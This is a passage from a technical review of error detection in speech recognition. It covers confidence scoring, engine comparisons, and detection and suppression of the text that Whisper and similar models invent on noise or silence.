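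$$\mathbf{p}' = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\log \mathbf{p}}{\tau}\right)$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.90 and its two rivals have 0.09 and 0.01. At a temperature of 2, its probability falls to about 0.70. If it had ten rivals at 0.01 each instead, it would fall to about 0.49. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the candidates at each step, but it can change how tokens at different steps rank against each other, and therefore which tokens a threshold flags.

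Oneață and colleagues then combine the token scores into a word score *s* and convert it into a probability that the word is right, σ(α*s* + β), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. They fit α, β and τ on a separate set of transcribed recordings. α and β affect only calibration.

Oneață and colleagues used a recogniser trained on audiobooks to transcribe clean audiobook recordings, harder ones, TED talks and Common Voice, a collection of short sentences read by volunteers. Summing plain log-probabilities over each word gave an AUC of 0.82 on both sets of audiobooks, 0.80 on the talks and 0.65 on Common Voice, where the word error rate was 28.6%. They warn against comparing scores across datasets, since the recogniser makes different errors on each. They conclude that a strong simple method is to apply a learned temperature, compute the entropy of the result and sum it over the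 word.

Entropy takes account of the whole distribution at a step, including how the probability is spread among the rivals. Laptev and Ginsburg use a variant called Tsallis entropy:

$$H(p) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\Bigl(1 - \sum_v p_v^{\alpha}\Bigr)$$

The best results came with α = 1/3. Raising a probability to that power turns 0.90 into 0.97 but 0.01 into 0.22, so even a few unlikely alternatives raise the entropy considerably. The method then rescales the entropy exponentially, so that 1 means complete certainty and 0 means none, and gives each word the score of its least certain token. It needs no training apart from the choice of α.

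Laptev and Ginsburg tested it on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings. On the harder half, the AUC of their CTC recogniser rose from 0.847 with ordinary probabilities to 0.880. The area under the precision-recall curve for errors, which averages the precision of the flags over all levels of recall, rose from 0.32 to 0.47 on the harder half and from 0.15 to 0.31 on the clean half. Across both designs, they report an improvement of 1.5 to 4 times. The same measure for correct words was about 0.99 with either method, because nearly all the words were correct.

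Oneață and colleagues had found that plain entropy did slightly worse than log-probability in almost every setting. The results are compatible, because Tsallis entropy with α below 1 works much like a raised temperature, and entropy seems to help once the probabilities are softened.

Running a second recogniser for comparison may add little. Bondarenko and colleagues compared Whisper's transcripts with those of another recogniser, and with Whisper's own transcripts of the same audio slowed down. In neither comparison did disagreements between the transcripts consistently locate errors better than Whisper's token probabilities did, although seven recordings are too few to be conclusive.

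### Training a model to score the words

A confidence estimation module is a small neural network that learns from transcribed speech which words tend to be wrong. *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses one as a baseline. That module receives each token's probability, the highest probabilities at that step, the decoder's internal state, the encoder's representation of the audio and a set of alternative transcripts. It outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each word.

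Aggarwal and colleagues also tried a simpler design. They copied Whisper and replaced the decoder's last layer, which normally produces scores for the whole vocabulary, with one that produces a single number. The modified model receives the audio and a finished transcript, and scores each token in the transcript. A word's score is the score of its last token. They trained the decoder on about 1,700 hours of English from Common Voice and left the encoder unchanged.

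The table gives both methods' AUC for detecting word errors in transcripts from the large version of Whisper. "Softmax" is the lowest token probability in the word. The last two columns give results for copies of Whisper's smallest and large versions that were trained to score confidence.

| Test recordings | WER | Softmax | Module | Small copy | Large copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 10.1% | 0.862 | 0.884 | 0.897 | 0.944 |
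| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.6% | 0.783 | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.922 |
| LibriSpeech, harder | 5.3% | 0.809 | 0.849 | 0.870 | 0.920 |
| VoxPopuli | 7.1% | 0.736 | 0.706 | 0.733 | 0.773 |
| CHiME-6 dinner parties | 25.5% | 0.694 | 0.732 | 0.865 | 0.898 |
| Fleurs | 6.3% | 0.764 | 0.735 | 0.785 | 0.828 |
| Audiobooks, French | 8.6% | 0.711 | 0.709 | 0.810 | 0.896 |
| Audiobooks, Italian | 17.7% | 0.728 | 0.705 | 0.682 | 0.851 |
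| Audiobooks, Portuguese | 7.9% | 0.794 | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.863 |

The large copy did best everywhere, including on three languages it had not been trained to score. Aggarwal and colleagues write that the module consistently beat softmax, but its AUC was worse than softmax's on five of the nine sets. All five differ from the module's training data, and the researchers suspect that it learned patterns specific to Common Voice.

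Because the trained copy needs only audio and text, it can also score transcripts from other recognisers. On the harder LibriSpeech recordings, it reached an AUC of 0.938 on transcripts from an unnamed commercial service, compared with 0.862 for the service's own scores. In that use it is an outside checker rather than a form of self-flagging. Even for Whisper's own transcripts, the gain over token probabilities requires running a second large model.

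In July 2026, Jia and Van hamme took the opposite approach, using a module with only about 600 parameters. Beam search can output a correct token that ranked second or lower and therefore scored low, so the module receives the token's rank as well as its score. It also receives the four highest scores at that step and the summed scores of the tokens before and after it. These inputs all come from the winning transcript, so the module cannot detect when several competing transcripts in the beam scored almost equally well.

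On clean LibriSpeech recordings, the word-level version of the module reduced the expected calibration error from 1.67% to 0.35% and the maximum error from 17.91% to 8.17%. But the AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.899, so the better-calibrated scores were worse at ranking errors. With a transducer, another common type of recogniser, the AUC fell from 0.908 to 0.768. Jia and Van hamme present this as a trade-off that suits applications with thresholds. It seems unfavourable for flagging errors, where ranking matters more than calibration.

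The module improved the ranking when its training data matched the test data. On Common Voice, where the recogniser's word error rate was 45.8%, the module had an AUC of 0.778 when trained on audiobooks, slightly below softmax's 0.792, and 0.891 when trained on 20,000 Common Voice recordings.

### Nine engines compared

Most of these tests used research systems. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) examined the scores that customers receive from eight commercial services and Whisper. (Korbinian Kuhn is not the Kuhn who worked on semantic entropy.) Their dataset had 90 English and 30 German recordings of three minutes each, made in realistic but fairly good audio conditions. They used the German recordings in an experiment in which people corrected transcripts.

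The comparison of engines used the English recordings. Nine engines produced 810 transcripts, and aligning these with the correct text gave 394,348 word pairs. Kuhn and colleagues ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, and excluded 7,489 words that the engines had left out, since these have no confidence score. They counted a word as flagged if its score was below a threshold. The table is sorted by AUC. Its figures are averages over transcripts, so F1 can't be calculated exactly from the precision and recall shown.

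| Engine | WER | Mean confidence | Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Rev AI | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Deepgram | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| IBM | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Whisper | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
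| Speechmatics | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| AssemblyAI | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| SpeechText.AI | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Google | 0.24 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

Precision ranged from 0.41 to 0.55 and recall from 0.36 to 0.64, so about half the flags were false alarms and about half the errors went unmarked. The AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.87. In 2018, Ragni and colleagues reported AUCs between 0.81 and 0.83 for lattice scores on much harder audio. Recognition accuracy has improved greatly since then, but these figures provide little evidence that the ranking of errors has improved too.

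Even these F1 values overstate how well the scores would work in practice. For each transcript, Kuhn and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1, which requires the correct text. A fixed threshold would give a lower average F1 than the table shows, unless it happened to be the best for every transcript. The best thresholds varied widely. For Whisper, they had a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so a threshold of 0.70 would have flagged far too much in some recordings and far too little in others. The choice of threshold does not affect the AUC.

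The thresholds also differed between engines, from 0.55 for AssemblyAI to 0.94 for Google, so a score of 0.85 means different things on different engines. Google's scores averaged 0.94 although its word error rate was 24%. A fixed rule such as "check everything below 0.8" would flag very different words after a change of supplier, or perhaps even after an update.

The average confidence of a whole transcript was a better guide to errors than the confidence of single words. Its rank correlation with WER ranged from −0.42 for AssemblyAI to −0.88 for IBM, where −1 means that higher confidence always went with fewer errors. For single words, the correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.27 to 0.54. These scores can help an editor decide which recordings to check first, but they are much less reliable for finding errors within a recording.

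The comparison used a single dataset and versions of the engines that are now at least a year and a half old. A more recent paper, *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026), tested a streaming recogniser from NVIDIA, which writes text while the speaker is still talking. The test, in October 2026, used meetings and dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. At the threshold where 70% of the flags were right, Tsallis entropy flagged only 4% to 19% of the wrong tokens, depending on the collection of recordings.

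Parashar and colleagues trained a scorer on the recogniser's internal states and output probabilities. At the same precision, it detected 33%, 39% and 49% of the wrong tokens in three collections, but only 10% in the fourth, for which they had less than an hour of training audio. A scorer trained on a larger collection of dinner-party recordings detected 24% in the fourth collection.

These figures do not cover all errors. Parashar and colleagues wanted to know when asking a speaker to repeat something would help, so they counted a token as wrong only if the recogniser wrote something different when given the same speech from a close microphone. They counted an error that appeared in both transcripts, such as a confusion between two words that sound alike, as correct.

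### Whisper in noise

Noise makes speech recognisers less accurate, which would matter less if their confidence fell to match. In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) tested whether it does, using the medium-sized English version of Whisper. They took 400 short sentences and added wordless noise with the pitch range and rhythm of speech at 29 levels. These ranged from +10 decibels, where the speech is ten times as powerful as the noise, to −18, where the noise is about 63 times as powerful as the speech.

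Huo and colleagues call a token overconfident if it is wrong and has a probability of at least 0.7. The table shows what share of all tokens were overconfident, and the expected calibration error before and after a repair.

| Speech relative to noise | Overconfident tokens | Calibration error | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 dB | 5.0% | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| 0 to 5 dB | 5.0% | 0.036 | 0.046 |
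| −5 to 0 dB | 5.1% | 0.038 | 0.076 |
| −10 to −5 dB | 8.1% | 0.057 | 0.052 |
| −15 to −10 dB | 12.7% | 0.112 | 0.061 |
| −18 to −15 dB | 22.4% | 0.240 | 0.135 |

The WER began to climb steeply below 0 decibels, but calibration held until between −5 and −10 decibels, so Whisper's confidence fell roughly in step with its accuracy in moderate noise. Laptev and Ginsburg saw a similar pattern in their recognisers down to 0 decibels, the loudest noise they mixed with speech. The models made more errors but gave them lower confidence. In the loudest noise that Huo and colleagues used, more than a fifth of all tokens were wrong but scored 0.7 or higher, so a threshold of 0.7 would not have flagged them.

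The confidence scores were well calibrated but mediocre at separating wrong tokens from right ones. Even in the mildest noise, the equal error rate was about 25%. This means that a flag set to make both error rates equal would miss about a quarter of the wrong tokens and mark about a quarter of the right ones.

The repair uses a small classifier to pick out tokens that are probably overconfident and a second network to choose a temperature above 1 for each of them, which can only lower their scores. Between −18 and −5 decibels, it reduced the calibration error from 0.086 to 0.036 and the share of overconfident tokens from 11.1% to 6.6%. Choosing one temperature for each noise level reduced the calibration error only to 0.082. But between −5 and +5 decibels the repair made calibration worse, probably because only about 30% of the tokens the classifier picked out were overconfident, so the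 repair also lowered many reasonable scores. The equal error rate in heavy noise fell only slightly, from 28.8% to 27.8%.

Before measuring confidence, Huo and colleagues removed obvious hallucinations, using signs such as a low average probability or a high probability that the segment contained no speech. The results therefore describe ordinary errors in noisy audio, not how confident Whisper is when it invents text. The filter could also have biased the figures in either direction. Dropping transcripts with a low average probability removes unconfident errors and makes the rest look more overconfident, while dropping repetitive loops probably removes some confident errors.

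### Words that are missing

An omitted word has no token to score, so a sentence that has lost "not" may contain only correct words with high scores. According to *FuseAlign* (2026), some recognisers are especially prone to miss faint speech and disfluencies such as hesitations.

Most tests of confidence scores exclude deleted words, which makes recall look better than it is. The engines that Kuhn and colleagues compared had an average word error rate of 11%, which implies a little over 40,000 errors. The 7,489 deletions would be roughly 18% of these. Counting deletions as missed errors reduces the average recall from about 52% to about 43%.

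Transcripts with higher average confidence can contain more deletions. When Ragni and colleagues selected transcripts by average confidence, raising the cut-off to about 0.8 reduced every kind of error, but raising it further left progressively more deletions in the selected transcripts. Deletions can also increase when recording conditions change. When Ragni and colleagues applied a Swahili recogniser trained on telephone calls to news and topical broadcasts, wrong words stayed at about 24% of the words spoken, but deletions rose from 8.3% to 19.0%, so someone looking only at the written words would have noticed little of the decline.

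Ragni and colleagues trained a network to predict deletions by estimating the probability that something is missing after each word. The AUC for deletions was 0.73 to 0.74, compared with 0.83 to 0.85 for errors in the written words. For deletions before the first word, it fell to about 0.65 in two of the three languages. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the small number of examples and the limited information the network received.

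Qiu and colleagues, at Google, estimate how many words are missing from each gap. Their model treats the number as a Poisson variable, a standard choice for counts, and learns its mean from the audio and the surrounding text. Adding up the gaps gives an expected number of deletions *D*. With the expected insertions *I* and substitutions *S* among the *L* written words, the estimated WER is

$$\widehat{\text{WER}} = \frac{D + I + S}{L + D - I}$$

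where the denominator estimates how many words the speaker said. For a transcript of 20 words with two expected deletions, one insertion and one substitution, the estimate is 4/21, or 19%. The word scores alone would suggest that 10% of the text is wrong.

An example from their tests shows how predicting missing words can also help a model score neighbouring words. A synthetic voice read an address beginning "upsal at", and the recogniser wrote "absolut", which the alignment counted as one deleted word and one wrong one. A model trained only on word errors gave "absolut" a score of 0.62, while one that also learned to predict deletions and whole-sentence accuracy gave it 0.24. Across about 14,000 voice searches, however, adding deletion prediction only reduced the typical error of the accuracy estimates from 0.226 to 0.216.

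Parashar and colleagues built a scorer that makes similar estimates, partly from the audio that the recogniser skipped before writing the next word. Their system uses these estimates to ask the speaker to repeat whatever came between two quoted words, so it can point to a gap without knowing which words are missing. In simulated meetings, this removed 16% of word errors when the reply came from a close microphone and 23% when it came from a synthetic voice. They have not yet tested it with real speakers, who might paraphrase instead of repeating themselves.

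A recogniser can also learn to write a placeholder where it is likely to make an error. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, ran the smallest version of Whisper on transcribed speech, then replaced the wrong words in its output with placeholders and added placeholders where words were missing. They trained the model on these edited transcripts, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct words and penalised errors, with about half the penalty for a placeholder as for a wrong or missing word.

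On clean audiobooks, the original model scored 0.860 on this measure, where 1 is perfect. Replacing words below a confidence threshold with placeholders raised the score only to 0.865, while the trained model reached 0.881. Putting placeholders exactly where the original model went wrong would have given 0.903. On recordings that mix English and Mandarin, the trained model improved far more, from −0.11 to 0.48, but much of that came from better transcription, as the share of words it got right rose from 59% to 74%. The combined score doesn't show how often a placeholder marked a missing word and how often a wrong one.

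## Tests of whether speech recognisers detect text nobody spoke

### Whisper's built-in checks

Whisper's software already includes a simple form of self-flagging. It computes three numbers for every segment of a transcript. The average log-probability is the mean of the logarithms of the *n* token probabilities:

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

The no-speech probability is the probability that the model assigns to a special token marking segments without speech. The compression ratio is the length of the text divided by its length after compression, and it rises when the text repeats itself. OpenAI's *Create transcription*, a reference page for developers, shows an average log-probability of −0.29 and a compression ratio of 1.24 for a correct sentence about a beach. That log-probability corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.75.

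The documentation site Mintlify lists Whisper's default limits as −1.0 for the average log-probability, 2.4 for the compression ratio and 0.6 for the no-speech probability. If the average log-probability is too low or the compression ratio too high, Whisper transcribes the segment again with more randomness, up to five times. It discards a segment as silent only if the no-speech probability exceeds 0.6 and the average log-probability is below −1.0 (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*). Whisper therefore keeps text with a high enough average log-probability, however high the no-speech probability is.

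A fluent invented sentence easily meets the requirement. Suppose Whisper invents an eight-token sentence. The first token has a probability of only 0.01 because nothing in the audio supports it, but the other seven have 0.9 each because they follow naturally from the words before. The average log-probability is (ln 0.01 + 7 ln 0.9)/8, or −0.67, well above the limit. The compression ratio is also low because the sentence isn't repetitive. Whisper keeps the sentence even if the no-speech probability is 0.95.

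Aparin and colleagues applied the default two-part rule to 26,963 recordings of noise and everyday sounds. The large-v3 version of Whisper classified about 87% of them as speech, and the small version 73%. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) describes a simpler rule that discards a segment whenever the no-speech probability exceeds 0.6. Both teams used UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 street sounds. With the small model, the default rule accepted 67% of the clips as speech and the simpler rule 12%. Other settings may have differed, but the gap suggests that the default rule often keeps a clip because the model is confident in its text, even when the no-speech probability is correctly high. With large-v3, the figures were about 96% and 76%, so the no-speech probability was often too low to reject the clip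 under either rule.

Some users don't have even these checks. Zolkepli (2026) notes in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that vLLM, a common program for running models on servers, offers none of Whisper's thresholds.

### A test set labelled by listeners

Clips without speech are easy to score because any text is wrong, but most recordings that people transcribe contain speech. *HALAS*, published by Barański and colleagues in June 2026, covers recordings with speech. They ran seven recognisers, four from the Whisper family and three from NVIDIA, on 57,390 short clips from 119 hours of English earnings calls with speakers from 27 countries. For each clip, they averaged the word error rate across all pairs of transcripts. Annotators then worked on the clips with the most disagreement.

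Two people listened to each clip and marked the invented words in all seven transcripts, and a third person settled any differences. The first two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The finished set has 3,611 clips. The share of clips with a fabrication ranged from 21.4% for CrisperWhisper, a modified version of Whisper, to 43.8% for Whisper large-v2, but these figures do not represent rates in everyday use.

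On average, just ten phrases made up 55% of a recogniser's fabrications, and thirty made up 75%. Thirteen phrases appeared in the lists of all seven recognisers, including "you", "okay", "thank you" and "question". A language model rated more than a quarter of Whisper large-v3's fabrications as seriously distorting the meaning.

The shared phrases weaken the check of running a second recogniser and flagging the places where the two transcripts differ. If both write "thank you" over the same noise, the comparison flags nothing. *HALAS* can't show how often this happens, because clips on which all seven recognisers invented the same words would show little disagreement, so few such clips would have entered the set.

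Recognisers may also invent the same text because developers train some of them on Whisper's output. Zolkepli lists several examples, including two recent NVIDIA models, and notes that the developers first filter out transcripts that look invented. According to Zolkepli, this filtering removes the examples that could teach a new model when to write nothing. A second recogniser should be more useful for detecting loops, because on clips where large-v3 got stuck repeating itself, the faster turbo version did so only 17.2% of the time.

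### Reading the decoder's internal states

Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, used *HALAS* to compare ways of detecting fabrications by Whisper large-v3. The set has 2,866 training clips and 745 test clips, with the test clips taken from different meetings than the training clips. The table gives the F1 scores of the main detectors.

| What the detector uses | Needs the correct transcript? | F1 |
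|---|---|---|
| Whisper's three built-in values | No | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash reading the text | No | 32.8% |
| Statistical features of the text | No | 37.7% |
| Whisper's decoder states | No | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash reading the text | Yes | 58.7% |
| Statistical features of the text | Yes | 62.8% |
| Text features and decoder states combined | Yes | 68.3% |

The built-in values were very poor at detecting fabrications. About 15% of the test clips contain a fabrication, so flagging every clip would give an F1 of about 26%. A looser threshold might have helped a little, but Jasiński and colleagues conclude that these values cannot distinguish fabrications from other effects of poor audio.

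Text features that can be calculated without a correct transcript include characters per second, the rate of repetition and perplexity, which measures how unlikely another language model finds the text. Characters per second was the best single feature, with an AUC of 0.68, because invented text often has too many words for the length of the clip. Repetition had an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. Loops occurred in only 0.5% of Whisper's transcripts, which also limits what the built-in compression ratio can detect.

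The decoder states were far more informative. Whisper's decoder has 32 layers, each of which produces a vector for every token. Linear probes on single layers had an AUC of up to 0.82, with the best results in the middle layers. Averaging the vectors over the transcript worked better than taking their highest values. Jasiński and colleagues infer that a fabrication shifts the decoder's state as a whole rather than causing an isolated spike. Such a shift helps a detector judge a whole clip but could make it harder to locate the invented words.

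The paper's best self-flagging detector is a small recurrent network that reads the sequence of vectors from one or two layers both forwards and backwards. On the test clips, it had a precision of 58.1%, a recall of 66.7%, an F1 of 62.1% and an AUC of 0.85. At one point the paper reports an F1 of 65.5% and an AUC of 0.876 as test results, but these are cross-validation figures from the training clips. The detector's test F1 nearly equals that of the text features with the correct transcript. The combined detector had an F1 of 68.3%, but it also depends on that transcript, so it does not count as self-flagging.

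Jasiński and colleagues also compared the fabrications missed by the decoder-state detector with those missed by the text-feature and Gemini detectors that used the correct transcript. All three caught 39% of the fabrications, mostly inventions of several words. All three missed 12%, nearly all single function words such as "was" or "the". The decoder-state detector caught 59% of one-word fabrications. In clips longer than eight seconds, its recall rose to 75%, perhaps because it had more text.

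These scores apply to whole clips, so a flag means that a clip probably contains a fabrication, and the reader still has to find it. *HALAS* marks the exact fabricated words, but Jasiński and colleagues did not train or test their detectors on those labels.

The detectors also need labelled examples of the recogniser's own fabrications, though these may not have to come from exactly the same kind of recordings as those being checked. Barański and colleagues trained a simpler decoder-state probe on *HALAS* and tested it on recordings with added non-speech sounds. It reached 81.6% precision and 73.3% recall, better than on *HALAS* itself.

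### Precision at everyday rates

Jasiński and colleagues do not report a false positive rate, but their other figures imply one. The calculation that follows is the author's arithmetic and does not appear in their paper. Let π be the share of clips with a fabrication, *P* the precision and *R* the recall. The detector's errors are the fabrications it misses and the sound clips it flags, so

$$1 - \text{accuracy} = \pi(1 - R) + \pi R\left(\frac{1}{P} - 1\right)$$

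With an accuracy of 87.7%, the estimated share of clips containing fabricated text is about 15.1%. False alarms make up about 7.3% of all clips, or 8.6% of those without fabricated text.

If 1% of 10,000 clips had fabricated text in their transcripts, the detector would flag 67 of those 100 clips and about 850 of the other 9,900. Its precision would be about 7%.

This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the *HALAS* clips are unusually hard and a detector would probably raise fewer false alarms on clear speech. Even a precision of 7% could be useful to someone with time to check. A reviewer who listened to the flagged clips, about 9% of the total, would find two thirds of the fabrications. But most of the flagged clips would contain no fabrication, and a reviewer who got used to false alarms might begin to ignore the flags.

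### Attention to the audio

A model's attention weights provide another internal signal of fabrication. At each step, its attention heads give every position in the audio and the text so far a weight that determines how much it contributes to the next token. In a correct transcript, the focus of some heads moves steadily forward through the audio as the text grows. During a fabrication, it may return to the start of the recording.

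Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, tested this signal in April 2026 on Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, two language models that accept speech. For each head, they measured how much attention went to the audio compared with the text already written:

$$\text{audio ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{audio}}}{A_{\text{audio}} + A_{\text{text}}}$$

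where each *A* is a sum of attention weights. They also measured how similar the audio weights were from one step to the next, and how widely each head spread its attention over the audio and over the prompt. After averaging these values over the transcript, they trained a simple classifier on 40,000 recordings of speeches in the European Parliament, in four languages.

The labels came from an automatic rule that counted a transcript as fabricated if its word error rate plus a score for changed meaning exceeded 0.7. On 1,950 transcripts that the researchers had labelled by hand, the rule had a precision of 97.9% but a recall of only 44.3%. It therefore labelled more than half the real fabrications as sound in both the training and the test data. The results apply mainly to severe cases, and some of the apparent false alarms may be real fabrications.

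The table compares the attention measures with mean token entropy, which needs only the output probabilities. PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve. The telephone recordings are conversations from the CALLHOME collection.

| Model and signal | PR-AUC, parliament | PR-AUC, telephone | Telephone clips flagged | Telephone clips labelled fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral, token entropy | 0.44 | 0.59 | 16% | 16% |
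| Voxtral, audio ratio | 0.67 | 0.58 | 29% | 16% |
| Voxtral, 99 selected attention values | 0.66 | 0.64 | 30% | 16% |
| Qwen, token entropy | 0.49 | 0.67 | 38% | 21% |
| Qwen, audio ratio | 0.56 | 0.60 | 67% | 21% |
| Qwen, all attention values | 0.58 | 0.61 | 76% | 21% |

On the clean parliamentary speech, the audio ratio raised Voxtral's PR-AUC from 0.44 to 0.67. The ratio's flags had 68% precision and 61% recall, compared with 55% and 34% for token entropy. These results are impressive given that only about 3% of the clips count as fabricated. The gain for Qwen was much smaller.

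On telephone speech, the Qwen detectors flagged between 67% and 79% of the clips, although only 21% counted as fabricated. Waldendorf and colleagues attribute the excess to the threshold because the PR-AUC did not fall. This is weak evidence, since PR-AUC tends to rise when fabrications are more common, and they were about six times as common in the telephone recordings. Either way, anyone using such a detector would need labelled recordings from each new setting to choose a threshold.

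Token entropy beat every attention measure for Qwen on the telephone recordings. Waldendorf and colleagues suggest that noisy conversation makes the model more uncertain, which helps uncertainty measures such as entropy. The labels may also have contributed, because the automatic labelling rule relies partly on word error rate and the researchers had checked it only on parliamentary speech. In noisy calls, the rule may label badly misheard clips as fabricated, and token probabilities are better at finding mishearings.

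The classifiers also failed to transfer to speech translation. In tests by Waldendorf and colleagues, they flagged 84% to 90% of the outputs and ranked them only slightly better than chance. Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026) likewise found in *Walking Through Uncertainty* that the best uncertainty measure for detecting unreliable answers to questions about audio varied with the model and the test.

### Recordings with no speech at all

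Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips of noise, silence and everyday sounds. They had removed everything whose tags suggested voices or music. Whisper still wrote words for 40.3% of the clips. The most common outputs were:

| Invented text | Share of all inventions |
|---|---|
| thank you | 24.76% |
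| thanks for watching | 10.32% |
| so | 3.80% |
| thank you for watching | 2.58% |
| the | 2.50% |
| you | 2.24% |

Credits such as "subtitles by the amara org community" appeared further down the list. The researchers trace such phrases to the video subtitles in Whisper's training data. At least one output was an obscene threat.

The length of a clip affected how often Whisper wrote text more than the type of sound did. When the researchers cut or extended 200 sounds to fixed lengths, Whisper wrote text for 52% of the one-second versions, 12% of the ten-second versions and 62% of the thirty-second versions. The same sound often produced different text at different lengths.

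Because the phrases recur, software can search for them. The researchers built a list of phrases that Whisper had invented more than four times and that are rare in ordinary English. People often say "thank you", so the list excludes it and the filter can't remove it, even though it is the most common invention.

The researchers also added non-speech sounds before or after correctly recognised speech, which is closer to ordinary use. With ten seconds of added sound, 12% of the transcripts contained a loop or a phrase from the list, and with thirty seconds, 45% did. In a similar test with new sounds, removing loops and listed phrases cut the word error rate from 104.8% to 17.1%. Using a voice activity detector instead, which removes stretches without speech before Whisper runs, cut it to 8.0%, and using both cut it to 6.5%. The researchers detected no remaining fabrications after filtering,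 but they had searched for the same loops and phrases that the filter removes.

Zolkepli's results show that checking outputs against a list of known fabrications works best when something else has already established that nobody is speaking. On 4,421 real recordings in which a voice activity detector found no speech, large-v3 produced words every time, and about 54% of these outputs exactly matched an entry in a list of 40,891 known fabrications. On clips from the same source that contained speech, about a fifth of the outputs also matched.

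The reported rate of invention depends on what counts as output and on the recordings. Given 42 clips of quiet room noise, large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of them and at least a full stop for all of them. Zolkepli also searched several collections for loops and for words written where no one spoke. These failures appeared in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, an unedited collection of YouTube audio, but in 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts and YouTube audio that its makers had cut to the spoken parts. Tests on neatly cut speech will therefore miss most of these failures.

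Newer recognisers also produce text nobody spoke. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested three recent systems on 1,000 clips of noise, some with very faint speech. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the clips, and Fun-ASR did so for 29.3%.

Xu and colleagues, who work on recognising whispered speech, reduced the rate to 4.5% in their own system by adding a module that estimates how reliable the audio is. The module predicts the pitch of the voice at each moment, and large errors indicate that the signal lacks the normal features of speech. The decoder gives those moments less weight and also receives a summary of the uncertainty in the whole recording. The training data included 200 hours of pure noise, which may explain part of the improvement.

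### Suppressing inventions and losing speech

Several teams have tried to change Whisper's internal states so that it writes nothing when nobody speaks. Aparin and colleagues, who worked on the encoder, first trained linear probes to predict which non-speech clips would pass Whisper's built-in filter. For large-v3, the average AUC over all layers was 0.77 with ordinary activations and 0.80 with features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that rewrites each activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, so that each number may stand for a single feature of the sound.

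To steer the model, they picked the few features with the most weight in the probe and shifted each of them away from the values linked to invention:

$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} + \alpha\, \mathbf{s} \odot \bar{\mathbf{Z}}$$

Here **z** is the list of features, **s** contains +1 or −1 for the selected features and 0 for the rest, $\bar{\mathbf{Z}}$ holds each feature's average size, and α sets the strength. The symbol ⊙ multiplies corresponding entries. The autoencoder then converts the result back into an ordinary activation vector.

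Steering ten features at two layers of large-v3 reduced the share of non-speech clips that passed the filter from 86.9% to 27.3%. But the word error rate rose from 2.1% to 3.7% on clean English audiobooks and from 4.0% to 7.6% on harder ones. Accuracy fell much further in Chinese, where the share of wrong characters on one test set rose from 9.3% to 59.9%. Aparin and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder had seen no Chinese speech in training. Even without steering, passing the activations through it roughly doubled the Chinese error rate.

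Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala changed the decoder instead. They compared its activations on non-speech clips for which Whisper wrote text with those on clips that it correctly left blank. From the differences, they extracted the main directions linked to invention, only four in the case of large-v3. While Whisper runs, their method removes the part of each activation vector *h* that lies along these directions:

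$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha\,(hB^{\top})B$$

where the rows of *B* are the directions and α again sets the strength. This raises the no-speech probability on clips without speech, so Whisper's own filter rejects more of them. In effect, the method repairs one of the built-in flags.

The researchers tested the small, medium and large-v3 models on three collections of non-speech sounds. On average, the share of clips with invented text fell from 31.31% to 2.44% when they applied the projection to everything. A more cautious version, which applied it only if the original no-speech probability was above a low threshold, reduced the average to 3.74%. The table shows the averages for each model and the share of real speech that the filter wrongly rejected in clean and harder audiobooks.

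| Model and method | Non-speech clips with text | Clean speech rejected | Harder speech rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, original | 19.1% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Small, always on | 3.0% | 0.64% | 4.86% |
| Small, cautious | 3.1% | 0.41% | 2.58% |
| Medium, original | 27.7% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| Medium, always on | 3.5% | 5.68% | 16.87% |
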